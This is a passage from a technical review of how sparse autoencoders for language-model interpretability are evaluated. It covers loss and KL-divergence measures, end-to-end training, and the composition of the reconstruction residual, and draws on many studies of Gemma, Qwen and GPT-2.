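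Results from two large public collections disagree on how the loss increase varies with the splice site. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They found that the loss increase was consistently higher for residual stream SAEs than for SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same at all three sites. One would expect this if the loss increase depends on how much of the model's information passes through the reconstruction.

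He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that attention outputs were the worst site in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors there have larger effects later on. The disagreement with McDougall and colleagues may come partly from how each group defined an attention output. McDougall and colleagues used the attention heads' outputs before the layer's final linear map, while He and colleagues used the result after it. The models and text also differed, so neither ordering is safe to assume for a new model.

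The Qwen results also show that variance explained is only loosely related to how well SAEs preserve the model's predictions. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained notably less variance than SAEs at the other two sites, but they preserved the model's predictions better than the attention SAEs did. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues compared SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher target made little difference to variance explained but generally reduced the loss increase. Residual stream and MLP SAEs also varied with depth, preserving most of the model's performance at the first two layers, doing much worse at the next three, and then gradually improving.

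McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Neither collection converts its losses into compute, so their dictionaries can't be compared directly with the 10% figure for GPT-4.

### The choice between loss and KL divergence

Researchers also disagree about whether loss is the right quantity to start from. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the splice changes them to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.3 ln 3 − 0.1 ln 3, or about 0.22 nats, because the probabilities of the other two tokens have changed.

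Averaging over many tokens doesn't remove the difference between the measures. If r(v) is how often token v really follows a given context, the expected loss increase is

Σᵥ r(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)).

This is the formula for KL divergence with the real frequencies r in place of the original model's predictions p. The two measures would agree if the model's predictions were perfect, but where the model is wrong, a splice can move the predictions closer to the truth and further from the model, which lowers the loss and raises the KL divergence.

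Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, spliced SAEs into Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At early layers, with few active features, the splice reduced the loss. Loss recovered would then be above 100%, even though the spliced model was not perfectly faithful to the original, since it made different and slightly better predictions. They found that the effect was absent or much weaker in ordinary language models, so it is less of a concern there. Even there, smaller gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If a splice halves the probability of the correct token at one position and doubles it at another, the average loss is unchanged, while KL divergence is positive at both.

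The argument for KL divergence is that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's predictions, including its mistakes. The main objection is that some details of the output aren't worth preserving. If the spliced model gives the correct token a much lower probability than the original model did, the splice has probably destroyed something real. But if the only change is in how the model ranks several wrong tokens, the lost detail may be close to random, and an SAE that used features to preserve it would be fitting noise.

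KL divergence already discounts most of this noise, because it weights each token by the probability the original model gave it. Cutting a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00001 contributes only about 0.0002 nats. The original model's confident mistakes still count, and researchers often want to understand these. Suppose the original model gives a false answer a probability of 0.9 and the true one 0.1, and splicing in the reconstruction changes both to 0.5. The loss on the true answer falls by 1.6 nats, which looks like a success. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats, which correctly reflects that the spliced model no longer favors the false answer.

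I think the reply is right about confident mistakes, but it doesn't settle how small a KL divergence has to be.

Judging whether a reconstruction's KL divergence is negligible would require an estimate of the noise floor, such as the KL divergence caused by running the model at slightly lower numerical precision, a change that nobody thinks matters. The same KL divergence can also reflect different amounts of lost ability in different models. A large model can predict common words using a small part of its computation, so it could lose many of its rarer skills with little change in its average KL divergence.

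Researchers often use both measures. McDougall and colleagues evaluate their SAEs by loss increase, but fine-tune a few of them on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence. They rescale the KL term to the size of the squared error so that one setting controls the balance between them. A low KL divergence is weaker evidence of faithfulness for these SAEs, since they were trained partly to achieve it.

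### Averages that hide rare failures

Loss increase, loss recovered and KL divergence are all normally averaged over tokens, so a failure on a rare behavior can have little effect on any of them. Suppose a behavior matters at one token in 10,000, and the original model gives the correct token a probability of about 90% there, a loss of 0.1. Splicing in the reconstructions destroys the behavior, and the loss on these tokens rises to 10, a probability of about 0.005%. The loss on all other tokens rises by 0.1. The average loss then rises by about 0.101, of which the destroyed behavior accounts for about 0.001.

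The average increase in loss is 0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 9.9, or 0.101 nats, compared with 0.100 without the failure. With an original loss of 2 and a zero-ablation loss of 13, the failure lowers loss recovered from 99.09% to 99.08%. Average KL divergence is no better at revealing the failure, which adds less than 0.001 nats to it.

A larger test set makes the average more precise without making the failure more visible in it. The 128,000 tokens in the *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* test would include about 13 examples of this behavior, and the 2.1 million in the Gemma Scope 2 evaluation about 210. Either number would be enough to reveal a total failure if the researcher looked at those tokens separately. This requires knowing in advance which behavior to look for. (A later section covers statistical certificates built on the loss gap.)

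The average loss can also mislead if it is measured on text unlike that in the task of interest. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model. Loss recovered on held-out image captions was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. The researchers then replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and tested the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced activations only at the image tokens, but it dropped to near chance when they did so at all tokens, and the model failed to give coherent answers.

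Rajaram and colleagues think the likely cause is that the SAEs were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks used complex multiple-choice questions. If so, the SAEs reconstructed the images well enough but lost information the model needed to follow the question, and a loss measured on captions was unlikely to show this.

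## Why reconstruction errors of equal size do unequal damage

Two reconstruction errors of the same length can do very different amounts of damage because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others.

### Error direction and sensitivity

Let F be the part of the network after the splice. It turns an activation x into logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. For a small error e = x − x̂, a first-order expansion gives

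F(x̂) ≈ F(x) − J e.

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of x. If J e is close to zero, the error has little effect on the output. The corresponding approximation for KL divergence is

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J e,

where p lists the original model's probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. With a suitable choice of perpendicular axes, this is just the sensitivity-weighted sum Σᵢ sᵢeᵢ² from the discussion of variance. Doubling the length of a small error therefore quadruples the KL divergence, and rotating the error can change it by a much larger factor.

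Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, using the activation (3, 1). A's logit is 0.1x₁ + 2x₂ and B's is always 0, so A has a logit of 2.3 and a probability of 90.9%. One SAE reconstructs the activation as (2.5, 1) and another as (3, 0.5), so both errors have a length of 0.5. With (2.5, 1), A's probability is 90.5% and the KL divergence is 0.0001 nats. With (3, 0.5), the probability falls to 78.6% and the KL divergence is 0.054 nats, about 520 times as large. The second-order approximation of KL divergence gives a ratio of 400, the square of 2/0.1, which is the right scale but not exact for an error this large.

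In a high-dimensional space, a random error usually does little damage. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over the axes, so the expected KL divergence is the squared length times the average sensitivity. If the output depended on only one of 768 axes, a random error would do 1/768 as much damage on average as an equally long error along that axis. If the squared length is instead divided among the axes in proportion to wᵢ, each axis's share of the activations' variance, the expected KL divergence is the squared length times Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the sensitivity along axis i. This is larger than for a random error if the model is more sensitive to the axes along which its activations vary most.

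Sensitivity also depends on the layer, and a later section covers how depth amplifies an error in Llama-3-8B.

### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length. Gurnee replaced GPT-2's residual stream activations on 2 million tokens, one layer at a time, either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original activations as the reconstructions. The reconstructions did more damage at every layer, raising KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later re-ran the experiment in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

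Gurnee then ruled out some simple causes. SAEs tend to shrink activations, but rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the output. An SAE might also make similar errors at neighboring tokens, which would add up through attention while random errors cancel. When Gurnee altered the activation at only one token in each passage, the damage was smaller overall, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence at that token as the random point did.

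The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme tokens did not explain the gap either. But the gap varied a lot between tokens. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in length explained a larger part of the difference.

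Gurnee suggested several explanations without settling on one. A sparsity penalty may lead an SAE to drop features that are active on most tokens, when the later layers would work better with a rough version of every feature than with an accurate version of some. The network may also represent some features nonlinearly, the SAEs may have had too little training, or GPT-2 may be unusual. The random perturbations used as a baseline might also be too mild. If activations occupy only some of the available directions and the model is mostly insensitive to the rest, much of a random perturbation has little effect.

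Lee and Heimersheim tested whether the baseline was too mild. They confirmed Gurnee's result for random directions, then perturbed activations along the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The damage from these perturbations was generally much closer to the damage from SAE errors. At the middle layer they examined most closely, the KL divergences were nearly the same, but at other layers the match varied considerably. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) summarize this and a related study as showing that the effect disappears. This slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

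A realistic baseline can also be too harsh. Earlier work moved each activation toward another real activation, which removes part of the original as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim found that this did more damage than adding a difference between two unrelated activations, so it isn't a fair comparison for an SAE error. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations toward activations the model generates than to perturbations in random directions.

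The better baseline removes most of the reason to think that SAEs fail in a peculiar way, but it doesn't make their reconstructions less harmful. Judging an SAE's error by the effect of random noise of the same length would still underestimate the damage by a factor of 2 to 4.5. This result is also hard to reconcile with the finding in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that GPT-2's highest-variance directions affect the output less than random ones do, although that finding concerned only the top eight directions.

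Direction does not always make a difference. Engels and colleagues split SAE errors into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't, and found that each raised the loss in proportion to its size. (The next section covers what these parts contain.)

### Training on the output

Squared error gives every direction the same weight, so one remedy is to train the SAE on the model's output instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call this end-to-end training. They splice in the SAE's reconstruction at one layer and, keeping the language model fixed, adjust the SAE to minimize

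KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

Here y and ŷ are the original and spliced models' next-token distributions, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The loss has no term comparing x̂ with x. For small errors, the KL term is close to a squared error that weights each direction by how sensitive the model is to it.

A second version, which they call end-to-end plus downstream, also compares the activations at later layers. If the SAE is at layer ℓ of a network with L layers, the extra term is

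(β / (L − ℓ)) Σₖ ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²,

where k runs from ℓ + 1 to L − 1, x⁽ᵏ⁾ and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ are the activations at layer k without and with the splice, and β is a weight.

Braun and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary "local" SAEs on GPT-2. The table shows three SAEs from halfway through the model, chosen because they raise the loss by similar amounts from its original value of 3.139.

| Training | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase |
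|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needs about twice as many active features per token as the end-to-end SAEs to reach the same loss. With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raise the loss by less than 45% as much as the local one does. Giving the local SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably close the gap. However, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

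The end-to-end SAE preserves the output but reconstructs the activation badly. On tokens after the first in a passage, its reconstructions averaged 31% of the original activation's length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Even if a reconstruction that short pointed in the right direction, its squared error would be about 48% of the activation's squared length. GPT-2 can tolerate the shorter length because each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it.

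SAEs trained in these two ways also use their features differently. Braun and colleagues compared a local SAE with an end-to-end plus downstream SAE, both trained on activations near the end of GPT-2. They plotted the features with UMAP, which places similar directions close together on a flat map. One region contained the 593 local features mentioned earlier, about 2% of those in use, and only 2 features from the end-to-end plus downstream SAE. The 593 features had no obvious common theme, but they pointed partly away from PC1, which here is almost exactly the direction of the first token's massive activations.

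To test whether PC1 mattered at later tokens, the researchers replaced its value there with the value from a different passage. The KL divergence was 0.01, less than for any other direction among the top 30 principal components. The end-to-end plus downstream SAE kept the PC1 value at the first token, where it was useful, and mostly dropped it at later ones. Its reconstructed PC1 values had a correlation of 0.996 with the originals at the first token and 0.262 at later tokens. The local SAE also reproduced PC1 accurately at later tokens, which reduces squared error but has little effect on the model's output.

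Lee and Heimersheim added individual feature directions to GPT-2's activations and compared SAEs with an L0 of about 30. Features from the end-to-end SAE changed the output least, although one might expect them to have larger effects. Features from the local SAE had more effect than those from the end-to-end plus downstream SAE for short perturbations, but the difference shrank for longer perturbations.

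This doesn't contradict the loss results. Lee and Heimersheim tested features that were inactive in the passage, while end-to-end training rewards the SAE for choosing a good set of active ones. They also note that matching L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that training an SAE on the model's output makes each of its features especially important to the model.

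### A short fine-tune

Most of the improvement in loss doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trained SAEs on squared error alone, then added KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training budget. The fine-tuning loss is

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL),

with α reset on every batch so that the two terms are equal in size. This reduced the loss increase from splicing by 20–50%.

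Karvonen compared the short fine-tune with full end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B, using the same 500 million tokens. The fine-tune did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token and took about half the time. It did worse with 20 active features, and the loss was still falling when training stopped.

Other repairs gave similar gains. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, leaves the SAE unchanged and makes small, low-rank changes to the language model's weights. Karvonen also tried adding a small correction after the SAE, which achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. Adding such a correction to an already fine-tuned SAE brought little further improvement. Even a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, nearly the simplest possible, achieved more than half the gain. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source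 of damage that is easy to correct. We would expect this if much of the damage came from a few sensitive directions, though the experiments don't identify any.

The squared-error term is still useful during fine-tuning. Training on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss but much worse reconstructions, because many different activations can lead to similar outputs.

A smaller loss increase also doesn't guarantee more useful features. On SAEBench, fine-tuning ReLU SAEs made individual features better at detecting known concepts but worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained fully end to end scored notably lower on several measures than those trained on squared error, even though their loss was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs. Braun and colleagues had found no such drop in automated interpretability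 scores for the end-to-end plus downstream version. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may do worse because it can't shuffle tokens from different passages, or that it may find features that are closer to the model's own but that current benchmarks score as less interpretable. The second explanation would support using faithfulness as the standard, but there is no direct evidence for it.

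### Reaching the same output by a new route

An SAE trained to match the model's output might learn a feature that triggers a transformation in a later layer which the original model doesn't use on that input, and still produce the right prediction. Training on the activation largely avoids this risk. Braun and colleagues consider whether this is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. This is a fair defence of the goal, but it doesn't show that the SAE preserves the model's computation.

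The paper's own measurements suggest the risk is real. The pure end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the local SAE at every later layer, although both raised the loss by a similar amount. Its features also varied a lot between random seeds, so many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same outputs.

Matching the later activations reduced both problems. The end-to-end plus downstream SAE had errors extremely similar to the local SAE's in later layers, and its features were much more stable between seeds. However, the extra terms use squared error, so they can again reward features that matter little to the output. Even when average errors at later layers are small, the model may still use a different pathway on rare inputs.

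In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability in transcoders for a four-layer language model. They matched each feature to the most similar one from a second training run. With ordinary training on each layer's activations, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. With end-to-end training, these averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35. They are unsure how much weight to give this, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since every run could learn the same features from the data's structure even if the model doesn't use them.

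Transcoders at every layer are more likely to produce the output by a new route, because a later transcoder can learn to compensate for an earlier one's errors. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, where they modeled how reasoning training changes a model's MLPs. They kept the MLPs from before that training and added a small transcoder to each to supply the difference. Besides matching the final output and the activations at each layer, they used a "bridging" loss, which runs the activation from partway through one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalizes any difference in the output. A transcoder that relies on a later one to fix its errors does badly on this loss, because the original layers don't fix them.

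To check the result, Hu and colleagues replaced the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer, and measured the KL divergence from the original model. The divergence was always lower than when they replaced every layer, and it fell steadily as they replaced fewer. If the transcoders had been correcting one another's errors, using some without the others should sometimes have made the output worse. The single-layer test is more independent evidence than the other two, because the bridging loss had already trained the transcoders on those kinds of replacement.

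## The unexplained residual and what it contains

The error of an SAE has so far mostly been a quantity to reduce. It is also a vector, e = x − x̂, and researchers can study what it contains, as they would with any other activation. They call it the residual (which is distinct from the residual stream) or dark matter. An explanation of the network can safely ignore the residual if it is noise, but if it holds concepts that the dictionary lacks, the explanation is missing them too.

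### Three meanings of dark matter

"Dark matter" can refer to unexplained activation variance, unexplained influence in an attribution graph, or unexplained prompts. Shi and colleagues collected a figure for each from Anthropic's reports.

| Meaning | The percentage is a share of | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | The variance of activations at one layer | At most 35%, for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet |
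| Paths from error nodes | The weighted paths leading to the model's output | 39%, for a CLT on an 18-layer model |
| Unexplained prompts | The prompts that researchers tried | About 75%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Unexplained variance is the FVU of the earlier sections.

An attribution graph traces a model's output on one prompt back through the features that contributed to it. The features don't reproduce the model exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply the residual at each layer and token. Nothing in the graph explains an error node's value, and any influence that begins at one is therefore unexplained. (The next section covers the replacement score behind the 39%.)

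In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 30 million features. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. They also say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure does not mean that they explained a quarter of the model.

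No formula converts one of these percentages into another. Suppose error nodes supply 10% of the influence at every step of a graph. Tracing an output back two steps reaches an error node 19% of the time, and tracing it back four steps reaches one 34% of the time, although the residual is the same size in both cases.

A prompt can also remain unexplained for reasons unrelated to the residual. These graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which would have remained unexplained even with a perfect reconstruction of every MLP.

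### Predicting the error from the activation

In the most detailed study of unexplained variance, Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear function of the activation can predict the SAE's error. The toy SAE from the first section shows why this test is informative. If it had no feature along (0, 0, 1), its error would include the whole third coordinate of the activation, which a linear map can copy exactly. Its feature along (0, 1, 0) has a bias of −0.5, so the error in that direction equals the second coordinate up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for anything larger, which no linear function can match. Linearly predictable error is therefore a sign of missing features, while error that a linear function cannot predict suggests that the SAE has distorted features it already has.

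Engels and colleagues fitted two regressions for each SAE:

e ≈ B x + c

‖e‖² ≈ a · x + c′

The first regression predicts the whole error vector using a matrix B, and the second predicts only its squared length. The experiments used 329 SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. Each regression was fit on 150,000 activations and scored on 97,000 others. The experiments skipped the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which also excluded the massive activations at first positions.

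Each score is an R², the share of variance that a regression predicts. For the squared length, R² was between 0.70 and 0.95, and it was lower in the first and last few layers. Outside the first few layers, the full activation was a much better predictor of the length than the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's own length or the model's loss.

R² for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active. Engels and colleagues summarise this by saying that the regression predicts about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average over coordinates, which can differ from the share of the error's total variance that the regression predicts. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, the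 average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 26% of the total variance.

A linear function of the activation x can predict the squared length of the error exactly if the missing features have perpendicular directions yᵢ and each feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. Each feature that is present adds sᵢ² to the squared length of the error. If a is the sum of all the sᵢyᵢ, each of these features also adds sᵢ² to a · x, so the two match. Engels and colleagues argue that this still works approximately when directions overlap slightly and few features are active together. A linear function also predicted the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly, as expected if they are mostly sparse sums of features.

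The length result is weaker evidence of missing features than the vector result. An activation may represent what kind of text the model is reading, and activations from some kinds of text may be harder to reconstruct, for whatever reason. A probe could then predict the length of the error even if the error contained no missing features.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The prediction B x + c is the linear error, and the rest of e is the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the SAE's reconstruction.

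In the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Larger dictionaries improved only the linear part. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with dictionary size, but those layers had too few SAEs for a firm conclusion.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error somewhat on tokens that smaller ones reconstruct poorly, but those tokens remain hard to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, which predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less accurately the more the two differed in size. Consistent with this, when they split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly unchanged.

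Training a new SAE on each part of the error tests whether the two parts differ. The original SAE was chosen so that its linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. The new SAE trained on linear error left a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error left about 0.59. Features from the SAE trained on linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error.

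All three differences are in the direction we would expect if the linear error contains more missing features than the nonlinear error. But the first two are small, and an FVU of 0.54 is poor for an SAE trained on material that supposedly consists largely of clean, learnable features. Many of these features may be too rare for a dictionary of that size to learn, or much of the linear error may not consist of sparse features. As noted earlier, both parts of the error raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions.

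### Dictionary size and the fitted floor

For SAEs with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317),

where width is the number of features in the dictionary. At 16,384 features, the second term is 0.125 and the FVU is 0.31. At one million features, the second term is 0.034 and the FVU is 0.22. Making the dictionary 61 times larger thus removes less than a third of the error. Halving the second term takes about nine times as many features, and the curve never falls below 0.186.

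They interpret the curve as dividing the error into three parts: features that a larger dictionary would learn (the second term), linear error that would remain at any width, and nonlinear error. The last two make up the floor of 0.186. At 16,384 features the total linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, which puts the nonlinear error at roughly 0.155 and the linear part of the floor at 0.03. If the nonlinear error stays at 0.155, its share of the total rises from about half at 16,384 features to 70% at one million.

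The floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the error is irreducible. The table compares the fitted curve with an illustrative curve that has no floor, FVU = 0.704 × width^(−0.084). The two curves match at 16,384 and one million features.

| Features | Fitted curve | Curve with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.261 |
| 1 million | 0.220 | 0.220 |
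| 1 billion | 0.190 | 0.123 |

Within the range of typical dictionary sizes, the two curves differ by only about 0.01, but at a billion features one predicts an error over 50% larger than the other. Gao and colleagues also found that a power law with a constant described their SAEs best, so the case for a floor doesn't rest on this fit alone. Still, small changes in the measurements could greatly change the estimated floor.

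The floor also applies only to one way of decomposing activations. All the SAEs on the curve had about 60 active features, and allowing more would lower the error. A better encoder also lowers it slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but used a search procedure called gradient pursuit to choose which ones to activate and how strongly, without activating more of them. This cut total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A method that doesn't build activations from single directions might have a different floor or none.

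### What the residual could consist of

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features with strengths wᵢ and directions yᵢ, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. If an SAE learns the m most common features, but with slightly wrong strengths ŵᵢ and directions ŷᵢ, its error is

e = Σᵢ﹥ₘ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x) + Σᵢ≤ₘ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ).

The three terms are missing features, dense structure and errors that the SAE introduces itself.

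There is good evidence that dictionaries miss some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Dictionaries also contain "dead" features that are never active, so they are smaller in practice than their stated width.

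Dense structure is harder to identify. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2's activations. The error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Ignoring any constant term, making the SAE 64 times wider would reduce the error by about 15% on the random data and 66% on the real activations. If real activations contained an unstructured component, its error would therefore fall very slowly with width, and over a limited range of widths it would look like a constant term. The fitted curves are consistent with such a component but don't show that it exists.

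Curved structure could also explain some of the residual. Shi and colleagues mention a model that represents a character count along a curve in activation space. An SAE has to approximate the curve with many separate directions, each accurate only for a small part of it, so a closer approximation takes more features. But the approximation can keep improving as the dictionary grows, so curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor on the error.

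Shrinkage probably explains little of the residual. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If this were their only flaw, the squared error would be only 1% of the activation's squared length. The linear error would also have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They mainly attribute the nonlinear part to the remaining candidate, error that the SAE introduces. To check that their method could detect this error, they needed activations with known contents, so they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and passed them through the SAE again. They removed features from the dictionary to simulate missing ones, added noise to the input to simulate dense structure, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The correlation between their estimate of dense structure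 and the input noise was 0.98, and between their estimate of introduced error and the output noise it was 0.90. Each estimate had a correlation of only 0.10–0.14 with the other kind of noise.

This test shows that the method can separate the two in data that resemble SAE reconstructions. With random directions in place of the SAE's, the method no longer worked as expected, even without added noise. Whether it works on real activations therefore depends on how closely they resemble SAE reconstructions, and the residual is the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce.

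Missing features account for much of the linear error. Errors from the SAE plausibly explain the nonlinear part, but this is less certain.

### Recovering missing features in one domain

If a dictionary lacks features because they are rare, training it on text where they are common should help it learn them. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and also recovered more of the loss. Their most interpretable features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope examples included ones for the words "often" and "get".

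The residual shrank, and its composition changed. A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, as we would expect if the new features had filled gaps in the linear part. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. Taken literally, this means that specialising the dictionary increased the nonlinear error while reducing the total error.

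Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The researchers put all the questions into a uniform layout, which is easier to learn than the varied text that Gemma Scope has to cover. The comparison also doesn't show how well the medical SAEs would work on other subjects.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a method that keeps the general dictionary, trains a second SAE to predict the first one's error on text from a single domain, and adds the two outputs. On Russian text, this raised the variance explained for a Qwen model by 59%, from about 0.455 to 0.725. The model's loss with the reconstruction in place fell by 56%, to 2.06. These gains required more active features as well as new directions, but they are direct evidence that an SAE's error can contain a lot of structure that another SAE can learn.

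### What the network does with the residual

The residual's contents also depend on how the SAE was trained. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose residual is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction loss, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.01. Small changes along such a residual have almost no effect on the loss. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model's loss fell slightly, which *ScopeSAE* attributes to the removal of the residual.

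The residuals of ordinary SAEs can be essential. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits for specific tasks from SAE features and error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

In 2025, researchers investigated why, using one of these tasks on Gemma-2-2B. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go" rather than "goes". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs, then rescaled it so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every node fixed at its average value scores 0.

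This ratio is unstable when the model is unsure of the answer, because the denominator is then close to zero. They therefore kept only the third of prompts on which the model was confident. For an example circuit of about a thousand nodes, this lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts they kept and failed almost completely on the others.

Replacing the residual stream's error nodes at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced the model's score to 0.13. With those averages still in place, restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

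The researchers had suspected that the error nodes hold intermediate steps in computing these features. A feature might form gradually over several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer doesn't detect it until it is complete. In support of this, replacing only the error nodes in layers 11 to 18 with their average values reduced the score to about 0.3, while doing the same for a few early layers at a time lowered it only slightly.

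The restoration is weaker evidence than it appears, because at least one of the restored features represents a plural subject, which is most of what the model needs to choose the verb. Setting that feature back to its original value would help regardless of how the information was lost. For example, the error nodes might contain ordinary features that the SAEs lack, or the later layers might fail simply because a reconstruction without its error is unlike any activation they normally receive.

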